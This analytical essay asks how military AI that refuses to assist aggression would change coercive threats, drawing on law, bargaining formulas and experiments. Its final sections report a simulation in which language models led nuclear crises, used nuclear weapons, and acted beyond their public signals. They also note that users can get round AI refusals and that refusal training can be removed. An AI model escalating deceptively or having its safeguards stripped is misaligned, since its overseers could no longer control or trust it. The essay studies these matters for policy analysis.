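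American lawyers relied on a recommendation by the Organization of American States, a regional body, that its members act against the missiles, with armed force if necessary. The Charter allows regional bodies to deal with matters of peace and security, but Article 53 forbids them to take "enforcement action" without the Council's authorisation. The lawyers argued that the quarantine was not enforcement action, because the organisation had only recommended it and no member was obliged to take part. They also argued that the Council had in effect approved the quarantine by not condemning it.

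These arguments are clever but not very convincing. Warships that stop other countries' ships seem to be enforcing something, whether or not their governments were obliged to send them. Any permanent member could also use the second argument, since it could veto any Council resolution condemning its actions.

A system trained on the American lawyers' reading would have helped run the quarantine, but one trained on a stricter reading would have refused, leaving Kennedy to rely on human crews or on bargaining alone. Whoever chose the legal reading would therefore have decided whether the constraint removed one of the Cold War's best-known compellent successes. Several of Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb the missile sites, which even the more permissive system might have refused to do.

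### Reprisals and limited strikes

Governments sometimes bomb another state to punish it for a wrong and deter it from repeating it. Lawyers call this an armed reprisal. The International Court of Justice remarked, without examining the question, that armed reprisals in peacetime "are considered to be unlawful". It did not decide whether a state may take reprisals during a war, but said that any right to do so would be subject to proportionality.

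Self-defence is meant to stop or repel an attack, so the legality of a strike depends heavily on its timing and purpose. Bombing a missile battery that is still firing is self-defence, but it becomes a reprisal if done a month after the fighting has ended to punish the battery's owner.

Governments usually describe such strikes as self-defence. When the United States fired missiles at Sudan and Afghanistan in 1998, after the bombing of two of its embassies, it cited Article 51 and said it was acting to prevent further attacks. An AI asked to help with such a strike would have to judge whether more attacks were really coming.

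The same kind of strike can therefore be lawful or unlawful compellence. A strike to make an invading neighbour withdraw is lawful if it is necessary and proportionate, and a constrained system would help with it, but a strike to make a neighbour lower its tariffs is unlawful. Threats of reprisal can also be meant to deter, as when a government warns that it will shell a neighbour's port every time the neighbour's coastguard seizes a fishing boat. The shelling would almost certainly be unlawful, so the warning would be too. The lawfulness of strikes to stop atrocities, like those threatened over Kosovo and Syria, is more contested.

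Which threats survive depends heavily on whether the system refuses to help with small attacks. The UN General Assembly's definition of aggression includes bombardment but allows the Security Council to decide that an incident was too minor to count. A system designed with the same exception might help fire a few missiles at an empty airfield to put pressure on a government, while one that counted every unlawful use of armed force against another state as aggression would refuse. For a state that coerces others mainly with small strikes, this choice could matter more than any other part of the design.

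### What each strength of refusal changes

A system that refuses only to carry out aggression would have little effect on lawful threats if it applies the law correctly. A state could still make unlawful threats, and the system could even draft an ultimatum demanding that a neighbour hand over an island. That threat would be empty only if the neighbour knew about the refusal and the state needed AI to land its forces.

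Nuclear threats are an exception, because people still decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The United States, China, Britain and France have all made some public commitment to keep it that way, according to Schwartz and Horowitz, while Russia has not. A government whose army relied on constrained AI could still threaten a nuclear attack on anyone who came to Estonia's aid, as long as its missile crews didn't need the AI. But it would have to conquer Estonia first, which the constraint would make much harder.

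If the system also refused to plan aggression, unlawful threats would be only slightly weaker. The greater danger is that it would mistake a lawful plan for an aggressive one. The campaign to free Kuwait, for example, included bombing Iraq and sending tanks across its border. Planners had to start work long before the Security Council adopted Resolution 678, which authorised the use of force, so the system would at first have had to rely on Kuwait's right of self-defence to recognise the plan as lawful. That right was clear enough in August 1990, but governments also prepare for attacks that have not happened yet, when there is no resolution or victim to point to.

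A system that also refused to help threaten aggression would match Article 2(4) most closely. Designers would have to add this as a separate rule, because Resolution 3314 does not count threats as aggression. The rule would also break sharply with how governments behave. *Threats of Force and International Law*, a book on state practice, notes that states seem to use threats "with unlimited freedom" even though the law prohibits them.

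A state would lose almost no leverage from the extra refusal, but a system that classified threats by their wording could obstruct the Security Council, because Resolution 678 has the same form as an ultimatum over the island. The opposite mistake is also likely, since a system asked only to schedule a naval exercise might not detect that the exercise was meant to frighten a neighbour.

### Is it mainly compellence that goes?

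The constraint would allow a compellent threat like the ultimatum to Iraq, and it would forbid both conquest and deterrent threats that protect a conquest, so it is not a ban on compellence. Still, the threats a state would lose would probably be mainly compellent. Most deterrent threats are promises to resist an attack, which is lawful. Most compellent threats made in peacetime probably demand something that the state has no right to take by force.

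Sechser's data give some support for this. Of his 210 compellent episodes, 123 involved demands for territory, 99 for a change of policy and 23 for a change of leader or regime, and many involved more than one kind. These are mostly the kinds of demand that the International Court of Justice says a state may not back with force.

But the figures probably overstate the share of compellent threats that are unlawful. Sechser does not record whether a threat was lawful, and he counts a demand that troops leave disputed land as territorial, even if those troops invaded it. He also excludes threats between states already at war, and a defender's lawful demands would often be among them. Many of his cases also predate the Charter. The five years with the most threats were 1935 to 1939, when Germany and Japan made repeated demands on their neighbours.

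A threat is also more likely to survive the less it depends on AI. Seizing and holding territory takes large forces, and armies increasingly use AI to supply and direct them, so a threat to invade would be much weaker if the AI refused to help. Firing a few missiles at a neighbour takes far fewer people and could be done without AI. A constrained state could therefore keep some of its unlawful compellent threats, especially threats to punish a neighbour from a distance.

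## How a known refusal changes the target's calculation

A government that receives a threat weighs the risk of being attacked if it refuses against the risk of being attacked even after it gives up what was demanded. An anti-aggression constraint on the threatening state's military AI can lower both risks. Whether that state gains or loses leverage depends on which risk falls further.

Let V be what the target must give up, measured by how much the target values it, and let H be the threatened harm in the same units. Let d be the chance that the target suffers the harm if it defies, and c the chance that it suffers the harm even if it complies. Defiance then costs the target d × H on average, while compliance costs V + c × H. The target should comply when

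V < (d − c) × H

The right-hand side is the most the coercer can get. All of these quantities are the target's estimates, so a coercer that intends to attack still gets nothing if the target thinks the threat is a bluff. V includes humiliation and the fear of inviting more demands, which help make compellence hard.

Schelling's rule that the harm must be avoidable means that d has to be larger than c. Myerson (2018) concludes in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence* that a threat must come with a promise to respond better to better behaviour. Pauly uses the term "coercive assurance" for the promise to spare a target that complies. He distinguishes it from a reward because the coercer offers nothing new and only promises to withhold the punishment.

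### An invented example

Suppose H is 100, d is 0.6 and c is 0.2. The ceiling is (0.6 − 0.2) × 100 = 40, so the target will yield anything it values at less than 40. Now suppose the coercer's forces come to rely on AI that refuses to help with aggression, and the target knows this.

| | d | c | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal | 0.6 | 0.2 | 40 |
| Known refusal, unlawful demand | 0.1 | 0.05 | 5 |
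| Known refusal, lawful demand | 0.6 | 0.05 | 55 |

The demand for the neighbour's island is unlawful, so the neighbour no longer expects an invasion if it says no, and d falls to 0.1. It also has less reason to fear an attack if it says yes, so c falls to 0.05, but complying is now only slightly safer than defying. If the neighbour values the island at 30, it would have handed it over before but will now keep it.

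A demand that an invader leave occupied land is lawful, so the AI would help drive the invader out, and d stays at 0.6. But once the invader's troops have gone home and stopped fighting, attacking their country would be aggression, and the AI would refuse to help. The invader therefore has less reason to fear that the other side will pursue its retreating army and overthrow its government. An invader that values the occupied land at 50 would have stayed without this assurance but should now leave.

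Myerson (2007) argued in *Force and Restraint in Strategic Deterrence* that international restraints on a state's use of force may increase the influence of its military strength, because a great power needs others to believe its promises as well as its threats.

In this example, the gain on lawful demands is 15 and the loss on unlawful ones is 35. The gain could never be more than 20, because c started at 0.2 and can't fall below zero. A state that nobody suspects of attacking after the target complies would gain almost nothing. States that others fear and distrust would gain the most, but their rivals would be the slowest to believe that the constraint was real.

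### How much the ceiling moves

d falls from 0.6 to 0.1 only if the target believes the refusal would prevent five out of every six attacks that the state would otherwise have made. That requires forces that can hardly fight without AI. If the target thinks human crews could still carry out half of all the attacks, d falls only to 0.3. If c also halves, to 0.1, the ceiling for the unlawful demand falls by half, to 20.

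AI may also affect how much harm an attack would do. A constrained state could still threaten to have human crews launch missiles. If the missiles would do 30 units of harm instead of 100, and the target's original estimates of d and c apply to this threat, the state can still extract concessions worth up to 12 units.

The refusal also has to be reliable. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. It describes reliable refusal as an unsolved technical problem, since users have often got AI systems to do things that the developers meant to prevent. A target that knows this will expect the AI to carry out some of the orders it is supposed to refuse. The state then keeps some leverage for unlawful demands, and a target that complies has less reason to feel safe.

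Errors in the other direction, where the AI refuses to help with lawful operations, reduce the leverage behind lawful demands. If the target thinks the AI would mistake a third of lawful operations for aggression, and those operations could not go ahead without it, d for the lawful demand falls from 0.6 to 0.4. With c at 0.05, the ceiling is then 35, lower than it was without any constraint. With these numbers, the state loses leverage on lawful demands once the target expects the AI to refuse wrongly more than a quarter of the time. A system that refuses whenever it is in doubt could easily exceed that rate, particularly early in a crisis, when the facts are unclear.

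### Public and secret refusals

Because d and c are the target's estimates, a refusal that the target doesn't know about changes neither. The ceiling stays at 40 for both lawful and unlawful demands. The state can still demand its neighbour's island, and will get it if the neighbour values the island at less than 40 and never tests the threat.

A secret refusal therefore lets the state bluff but doesn't reassure its target. An invader deciding whether to withdraw still puts c at 0.2, because it can't know that the other side's AI would refuse to pursue it. The state can't have both advantages. Its ceiling is 55 for lawful demands and 5 for unlawful ones if it publicises the refusal, and 40 for each if it hides it.

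The bluff would also be fragile. If the neighbour defies the ultimatum and no invasion follows, it may assume the state's leaders lost their nerve, but other governments will start to wonder whether there was another reason. The refusal would be hard to keep secret because engineers, testers and staff officers would all know about it. If a legislature imposed the constraint by statute, it would probably be public from the start. If the state's own leaders didn't know about the refusal, they could issue an ultimatum in good faith and discover only at the deadline that their forces would not carry it out.

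A state could also lie in the other direction by announcing a refusal it never built in. This would tempt a state with a lawful demand and aggressive plans for later, because it might lower c without limiting what its forces could do. Other governments know this, so an announcement alone should not reassure them much, and they would want evidence about the systems themselves.

A state might try to make it known that its AI refuses aggression but leave unclear whether the AI would count a blockade or a missile strike as aggression. Targets would then still have some fear of small attacks. But even a target that had complied would be unsure whether the AI would refuse to carry out a final punitive strike.

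### Power, restraint and a survey experiment

Governments talk much more about threats than about assurances. Pauly counted the threats and assurances in the National Security Strategies that the United States has published since 1987 and found, on average, about thirteen times as many threats.

In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue that this neglect helps explain why powerful states so often fail to coerce weak ones. A stronger state is more likely to win a war, so its threats are easier to believe. For the same reason, it is more likely to make another demand after the target gives way. Power therefore raises both d and c, and their theory does not predict which rises more. A state earns a reputation for restraint by keeping its bargains and leaving compliant targets alone, and they expected such a reputation to lower c without lowering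 d.

They tested this in March 2018 on a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. Participants read about an imaginary crisis in 2025 in which China demands that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China's leader says he looks forward to peaceful relations but threatens "active measures" if Washington refuses. American experts in the story take this to mean provocations against US forces in the East China Sea.

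Cebul and colleagues randomly varied whether China or the United States had military superiority in the region. They also randomly varied whether participants read that China had kept to a 2020 agreement with Vietnam to divide a different group of islands or that it had pressed Vietnam for more. Participants then advised the government on a four-point scale from accepting the demand to rejecting it at all costs. They also judged, on five-point scales, how likely China was to put pressure on US forces if Washington refused and if it agreed.

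When China had kept its deal with Vietnam, participants rated its assurance about 0.35 points more credible, and its threat did not become detectably less credible. They were also about 13% less willing to resist the demand. Chinese military superiority made the threat about 0.45 points more credible and the assurance about 0.21 points less credible. On balance, superiority made participants more willing to give way. The researchers note that participants had started out unsure whether China would carry out its threat, which left room for power to make it more believable. If everyone already believed a coercer's threats, more power might gain it little and frighten its target into resisting.

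This is good evidence that people consider what will happen after they comply, though the effects are modest. The participants were members of the public, and governments may reason differently. The researchers found similar results among the participants who most resembled policymakers. They expect leaders to think further ahead, which would make assurance matter more.

However, the experiment is only a partial guide to what refusing AI would do. China's restraint in the story was a policy it could drop, and the participants learned nothing about its weapons. China's demand also looks more like the demand for the neighbour's island than the order to leave Kuwait. A reputation for restraint helped China press this demand by lowering c without changing d. A known refusal to commit aggression would also have lowered d if the threatened provocations amounted to aggression. The results therefore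 support the claim that a lower c makes targets more willing to comply, but they don't show that an anti-aggression constraint would lower c.

### The assurance dilemma

In 2017, hackers linked to North Korea locked the files on about 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 from each victim. The threat was credible, since the victims had already lost their files. But the hackers gave them little reason to think paying would get the files back, and Pauly reports that only about 300 had paid after a week.

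States have a harder version of this problem, which Pauly calls the assurance dilemma. The Watson Institute's *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, a summary of his 2024 article on the subject, describes it as a trade-off, because steps that make a threat more credible make the assurance less credible. A state that masses troops on its neighbour's border shows that it is serious, but it also looks as if it has already decided to invade. If this raises d from 0.6 to 0.9 and c from 0.2 to 0.6, the ceiling falls from 40 to 30, so the threat becomes less useful even though it is more frightening.

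Pauly gives several reasons why a target may expect punishment even if it complies. The coercer may want a war and be making demands only as cover. It may want to make an example of the target. In 1975, after Cambodian forces seized the American ship *Mayaguez*, Henry Kissinger argued for air strikes even if the crew was already free. A coercer may also have other demands tied to the same punishment, so meeting one does not remove the threat. An ally or a hostile legislature may punish the target independently. The concession may also reveal something, such as a hidden weapons programme, that makes the coercer want to attack.

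An anti-aggression constraint would help with some of these fears more than others. It would obstruct a war of conquest that began with sham demands or a punitive raid on a target that had already complied. It would also give some protection to a government that confessed to a secret weapons programme, since the confession alone would not give anyone the right to bomb it. It would do little about an unconstrained ally or a legislature that wanted to keep sanctions in place.

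Pauly observes that a coercer could reassure its target by giving up the means to punish it, but would then have nothing to threaten it with. In his account, the best threat is one that the target disarms by complying. In 2016 Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, threatened to send Syrian refugees into the European Union unless the EU paid for their care. The payments helped keep the refugees in Turkey, which made the threat harder to carry out. A lawful threat by a force whose AI refuses aggression would work in a partly similar way, because the AI would usually refuse to attack an invader that had left.

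This works only if everyone can tell whether the target has complied. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq destroyed its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes but never fully admitted what it had done, and the United States did not believe it had disarmed. To decide whether Iraq was still violating its obligations, an American AI in the 1990s would have had to rely on intelligence from the agencies that suspected it was.

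### Libya's disarmament

Libya's decision to give up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003 is Pauly's best case for the importance of assurance. The timing, as Pauly reconstructs it, doesn't fit very well with the popular explanation that the invasion of Iraq frightened Libya's ruler, Muammar Qaddafi, into abandoning the programme. President George W. Bush and Vice President Dick Cheney both promoted that explanation in their 2004 election campaign.

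American threats became much more credible after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Qaddafi responded by spending more on his nuclear programme. In late 2001 or early 2002, Libya paid between $100 million and $200 million for a complete uranium enrichment plant from A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani who sold nuclear technology on the black market. When secret talks with the United States and Britain began in March 2003, Qaddafi suspected a trap and told his foreign minister that the two governments would use any admission about Libya's weapons against him, as he believed they had done with Saddam Hussein.

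The invasion of Iraq had given Qaddafi more reason to think that the Americans would attack if he kept his weapons (a higher d), but also more reason to think that they would attack if he admitted to having them (a higher c).

The United States and Britain brought c down gradually. In 1998 they separated their demands, so that Libya could end UN sanctions by handing over two suspects in the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, in Scotland, while American sanctions remained tied to its weapons. Libya handed over the suspects the next year. In 2003 the two governments kept the talks secret from Israel and from American officials who might have wrecked them. That October they seized a shipment of centrifuge parts bound for Libya and told Qaddafi privately instead of announcing it. His son later said that this discretion persuaded his father that they were sincere. The seizure also showed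 the Libyans that a confession would reveal little that the two governments did not already know.

In mid-December, American troops captured Saddam Hussein, and Libya tried to postpone announcing its disarmament. In a half-hour phone call, Tony Blair, the British prime minister, promised Qaddafi that Britain and the United States would respond well if he was open about his weapons. Libya made the announcement on 19 December.

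Pauly persuasively explains why Libya hesitated, but his evidence comes mostly from American and British officials and from Qaddafi's son. Nobody knows what happened to the Libyan government's own records after 2011, and Pauly admits that he has less direct evidence of how Tripoli read some of the signals. He also acknowledges that Iran made partial nuclear concessions in 2003 without much assurance, when the invasion of Iraq had just made American threats look very serious. A target that is frightened enough can sometimes give in even when the promise it gets in return is weak.

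In 2006, Britain and Libya each promised in writing not to use or threaten force against the other's territory or independence. In 2011, Qaddafi tried to crush an uprising, and American and British aircraft helped the rebels overthrow him. According to Pauly, participants' memoirs suggest that the 2003 bargain hardly came up when President Obama and his advisers debated whether to intervene. North Korean officials have since cited Libya's fate as a reason to keep their nuclear weapons.

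An anti-aggression constraint would probably not have saved Qaddafi. In March 2011 the Security Council authorised force to protect Libyan civilians, so a constrained AI could have helped with the bombing. It might have refused once the campaign began to support overthrowing the government, which some states said exceeded the Council's authorisation. The constraint offers assurance only against unlawful force, and a ruler who kills large numbers of his own people may give other states lawful grounds to attack him.

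The constraint would also have weakened the American threat in 2003. Libya had attacked nobody, and the Council had not authorised force against it, so an invasion to destroy its weapons programme would almost certainly have been aggression. The remaining pressure would have come from sanctions, which had hurt Libya badly. Its oil output was half what it had been in the 1970s, and a quarter of its workforce was unemployed. Sanctions alone might have been enough to get a deal, since Libya most wanted the American ones lifted, but a deal would have been slower and less certain.

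### Whether lawful threats would really work better

The claim that refusal makes lawful threats more effective depends on c falling. But c may not fall very far, because the state could remove the constraint, attack without the constrained AI, or leave its sanctions in place.

The most serious problem is that the refusal can be removed. Patell and Guest note that anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. A military that runs its own copy may well have the weights. It would have to show other governments that its systems refuse aggression, that nobody has altered them since, and that it has no undisclosed systems without the constraint. Methods for verifying these claims are still at an early stage, and a military would be reluctant to let a rival inspect its best models. The state's leaders could also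 be replaced or change their minds.

Several measures could make the limit more believable. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications and adopting institutional rules that make this provision harder to remove. A government can also commit itself publicly, although they doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. More speculatively, it could place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its word. They expect no single measure to be enough, but think that several together might reassure a rival that was already uncertain about American intentions.

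They have a very demanding case in mind, in which one country could use AI to dominate all the others and would gain enormously from breaking its promise. An invader deciding whether to withdraw from a border province needs much less reassurance. It wants to know that the other side won't attack in the following weeks or months. If removing the constraint and testing the altered system took that long, the invader would have time to prepare, and it could also send its troops back. Libya gave up equipment that it could not quickly replace, so it needed a promise that would last for decades, which a constraint that a later government can remove does not provide.

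The ease of removal also weakens the leverage objection. If a target believes that the state would remove the constraint when it wanted to attack, then d stays high for unlawful demands and the state loses little leverage by adopting the constraint. Critics therefore can't easily argue both that the constraint is too weak to reassure other states and that it takes away the state's power to coerce them.

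The two effects need not be equal. A government would need time and money to remove the constraint and would damage its reputation by doing so. It would probably accept this more readily to punish open defiance than to attack a country that had just done what it asked. A constraint that was hard but possible to remove might therefore lower c more than d, even for an unlawful demand. If d fell from 0.6 to 0.5 and c from 0.2 to 0.05, the ceiling would rise from 40 to 45, and the constraint would have made an unlawful threat slightly more effective. This is conjecture, but a constraint that the target only partly believes will hold could have effects its designers would not want.

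The target cares about the chance of harm from anyone, so c also includes harm from human crews, nuclear weapons and allies whose AI has no such constraint. If these account for half of the original 0.2, c can't fall below 0.1, and the ceiling for the lawful demand is at most 50. In 2003 the United States kept Israel out of the Libyan talks partly because an Israeli air strike could have ruined them, and no limit on American weapons would have prevented one. A constrained system could refuse to guide an ally's aircraft to targets in a country that had complied. But an ally that didn't need the help could still attack, and the state could offer the target only diplomatic pressure on that ally.

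The constraint doesn't cover sanctions, because they are not armed force. When a coercer threatens both force and sanctions, the ceiling is the sum of a term for force and a term for sanctions, and the refusal changes only the term for force. Suppose sanctions would do 50 units of harm, and the target expects an 80% chance of suffering them if it defies the coercer and a 50% chance if it complies. Sanctions then add (0.8 − 0.5) × 50, or 15 units, to every ceiling in the example. A state that could no longer threaten to invade for the island would still have the 15 units from sanctions.

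The 50% is the weak point for lawful demands. Pauly expects sanctions relief to be harder to promise than restraint in the use of force. A state that has not yet attacked only has to keep holding back, whereas sanctions are usually already in place and have to be lifted. In the United States, lifting them can require Congress to act, and between 2009 and 2019 the Treasury added twice as many people, companies, ships and aircraft to its sanctions lists as it removed. Saddam Hussein told his advisers in the 1990s that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and stopped cooperating. American AI that refused to attack a compliant Iraq would not have changed that choice.

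## Experiments on threats made or carried out by machines

If military AI that obeyed every order would make threats much more effective than human crews can, a state that adopts an anti-aggression constraint also forgoes that extra leverage. Governments have almost never threatened each other with such AI, so the evidence comes from theory, survey experiments and simulated crises.

### Cheap weapons and believable threats

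*Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats* (Sterbenz and Trager, 2019) begins with the problem of bluffing. Every government would like to get its way with an empty threat, so targets tend to doubt threats that require no sacrifice. A government can show that it is serious by doing something a bluffer would be reluctant to do. It can make a sacrifice in advance, such as moving an army to the border, or arrange to lose something if it backs down, for example by staking its reputation in public.

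How much a government must pay to be believed depends on how much the war would cost it. A state is willing to fight if

p × v − k > 0

where p is its chance of winning, v is the value of what it wants and k is what the war would cost it. Suppose a strong state values its neighbour's island at 30 and has a 90% chance of winning. If a war fought by human crews would cost it 40, fighting is worth 27 − 40, or −13, and its threat is a bluff. If autonomous weapons cut the cost to 10, fighting is worth 17. The neighbour can do the same sum, so the state no longer needs an expensive show of force to be believed.

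Drones reduce a strong state's losses much less in a war against an equal, because most of those losses come from enemy attacks on its cities, which drones do little to prevent. Sterbenz and Trager think that massing cheap weapons against a nuclear power would show almost nothing about a government's willingness to fight. They expect governments in such disputes to keep risking soldiers' lives, and expect this to become a stronger signal of resolve as fewer wars require it.

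Even against weak states, the new leverage has drawbacks. Moving drones to a border is so cheap that it shows little except that the war would be cheap too. A very strong state also risks little by making a demand in private, so its private demands are less informative. Sterbenz and Trager therefore expect strong states to rely more on their reputations, and sometimes to fight over small issues to protect them. They also predict more threats over minor issues, because some disputes not worth a war at a cost of 40 are worth one at a cost of 10. They suggest that American drone campaigns in Pakistan and Yemen may be early examples, but they do not test the idea.

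These experiments mainly test whether the target believes the threat, and provide little evidence about whether it expects to be spared if it gives in. In the compliance inequality, cheap weapons should raise both d and c, because a state that can attack cheaply before the neighbour complies can also attack cheaply afterwards. A neighbour that expects this may see no point in handing over the island.

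Much of the reduction in a state's own casualties may not depend on AI. Sterbenz and Trager note that the United States lost a tenth of its aircrew in Vietnam but no pilots in 568 drone strikes between 2002 and 2015. Human pilots flew those drones remotely. A state whose AI refused aggression could still use remotely controlled aircraft, though it would need many more operators than a state with autonomous ones.

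If the theory is right, a constrained state mostly gives up extra leverage over weak neighbours in disputes that would not otherwise be worth a war. Few of those disputes would give it lawful grounds to use force.

### Automated nuclear threats

Automation could also make threats more believable by taking the decision away from the person who made them. A leader who threatens a nuclear attack on another nuclear power is threatening something close to suicide, so the target may expect the leader to back down. A machine that launches by itself makes backing down harder. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken.

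The Soviet Union came fairly close to building such a machine. Its Dead Hand system, once activated, used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a junior officer in a bunker, so a launch still required a person to act.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with two versions of Putin's nuclear threat over Estonia. In one, people control the launch. In the other, Putin announces that an AI system will launch a weapon automatically if Russia's early-warning sensors detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that the order is real.

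| | British public, September 2023 | British public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Did automation make the threat more credible? | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes | No clear difference |
| Did it make people less willing to defy the threat? | Yes | No clear difference | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Did it raise the perceived risk of an accidental launch? | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No clear difference |

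In the first study, 20% of those who read about the automated system strongly opposed using missiles or aircraft to help Estonia, compared with 10.9% of those who read that Putin would decide, but between 42% and 47% of each group supported using them. The researchers worried that their wording had exaggerated the contrast, so for the second study they removed the sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin. The effect on credibility remained, but the effect on willingness to defy Russia was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

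The politicians' answers are harder to explain. They put the chance of a Russian nuclear strike at about 39% in both versions, yet were less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimate when a computer was involved, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The result could also be partly due to luck, since only 117 people took part and the other two measures showed no clear difference.

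*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the study, also reported reactions to a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. The politicians put the chance of a nuclear strike at 34.3% after the vague warning, 38.5% after an explicit threat, and 39.1% after an automated one. On a seven-point scale of unwillingness to defy Russia, making the threat explicit moved them by 0.39 points, and automating it moved them by a further 0.18. The comparison is imperfect because everyone read the vague warning first, but it suggests that Putin could get most of the effect by making an explicit threat without automating it.

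Automation would probably work less well in a real crisis than in the experiments, because the participants knew that the system was switched on, while a real government might doubt it. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge this, and conclude from the politicians' answers on credibility that the incentive to automate is "somewhat limited". They also leave open whether automation would strengthen threats to use ordinary weapons, which matter more in most disputes.

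Their argument depends on a computer not caring that a nuclear attack would be ruinous, which they say holds unless somebody programs it to care. An anti-aggression constraint is programming of roughly that kind. A machine that refused to launch missiles to protect a conquest would prevent its leader from carrying out the threat instead of committing the leader to it. But a state that has promised to keep people in charge of nuclear launches, as the United States and Britain have, has already given up automated nuclear threats, so it would lose nothing further under the constraint. It could still automate some of its conventional defences against invasion, which by the same logic might make its deterrent threats more credible.

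### Language models in charge of a nuclear crisis

In the British experiments, people reacted to a machine described to them. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had language models play the leaders who make and receive the threats. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers that loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one more against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models.

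On every turn, each model first wrote an assessment of the situation and a forecast of its opponent's next move. It then publicly signaled what it intended to do and chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. At the nuclear levels, the program occasionally replaced a choice with a more extreme one to simulate an accident, and notified only the side whose choice had been replaced.

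Claude used at least a tactical nuclear weapon in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and simulated accidents twice escalated GPT-5.2's lower-level actions to it.

Nuclear attacks seldom made the other side back off. Payne counted 28 turns on which a model used nuclear weapons and the game continued, and the opponent de-escalated after only four of them (14%). Elsewhere the paper gives a rate of 18% for nuclear use, and 25% when the count includes nuclear signals and threats, but these rates are also low.

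Verbal threats did little better. The models made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them (27%).

This is weaker evidence against threats than it looks. Many of the threats were deterrent, such as a warning not to advance further. An opponent that held its position would have obeyed that warning, but Payne's count treats this as failure. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats and often did not follow through on them. Claude made only 34, and 29% of those preceded a de-escalation, close to GPT-5.2's 27%. Judging whether the threats had any effect would also require knowing how often opponents de-escalated without being threatened.

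### Taking ground without anyone's consent

Payne concludes that nuclear escalation worked mainly as compellence, because it "gains territory but rarely cows opponents into backing down". In Schelling's terms this is closer to brute force, because the targets usually lost territory without backing down.

After each turn of the simulation, a formula moved territory to the side that had chosen the more escalatory action, in proportion to how much more escalatory it was. A side won the game by gaining five points of territory. When a nuclear strike gained ground, this formula was the reason. The simulation can therefore show how often models chose to escalate, but not whether escalation would win territory in a real war.

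The rules also bear on Payne's most striking result, that no model ever made a concession. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The most accommodating option the models chose was to return all forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times, or about 7% of the time. Payne suggests that training may have made it easier for the models to escalate than to capitulate, or that they reasoned that any concession would ruin their reputation.

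There is a simpler explanation for at least part of it. A game could end in a territorial victory, a surrender, mutual destruction or the expiry of the time limit, but not in a negotiated settlement. A side that made a concession therefore had no reason to expect the other to stop, and it could lose ground under the formula. The instructions also discouraged concessions, and in one scenario they included a warning that appearing weak would drive allies to the rival. In effect, c was very high in every game, and a target in that position should resist even a threat it fully believes.

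The models' own behavior made assurance even harder. When Claude chose low-level actions, they matched its public signals 84% of the time. At the middle levels, which included the first use of nuclear weapons, its actions went further than its signals 70% of the time. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time overall. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, and no model ever told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the instructions prompted them to consider doing so. A government threatened by such a system would have little reason to trust a promise of restraint.

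### Restraint that opponents could exploit

Of the three models, GPT-5.2 was the closest to a military AI known to be reluctant to attack. In games without a deadline, it usually signalled restraint and then acted with restraint, and it lost all four of those games against the other two models. It had the larger share of nuclear power, 57% to 43%, but its opponents came to predict that it would not use that power, which Payne summarises as having gained credibility for passivity.

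Supporters of the leverage objection could fairly cite these games, since a state known to hold back lost to rivals that did not. However, GPT-5.2 held back whichever side it played, even when defending against an aggressor, which an anti-aggression constraint would not require. The four defeats are therefore evidence about holding back in general, and a designer could reasonably take them as a warning against building a system that refuses military work in every doubtful case.

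When GPT-5.2 played against itself without a deadline, the game lasted all 40 turns. Neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, and the territorial balance moved by only about half a point. Claude's game against itself reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. One game of each kind proves little, but the contrast fits the idea that restraint is less of a disadvantage when the rival is restrained too.

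The results changed sharply in games with a deadline:

| | Wins and losses without a deadline | Wins and losses with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline and in 17% of games without one. In one game with a deadline, the two sides competed for mineral deposits that would all go to whoever held more territory after 15 turns. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. In its written reasoning, it acknowledged that a nuclear strike was extremely dangerous, but added that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It chose a limited strike and won. In another game, Claude was close to victory on the eleventh of 12 turns and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened all-out nuclear war and won immediately.

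Payne attributes GPT-5.2's usual restraint to training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce more like the ones they prefer. On this view, the training sets a high threshold for escalation but does not rule it out. Payne adds that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm the cause.

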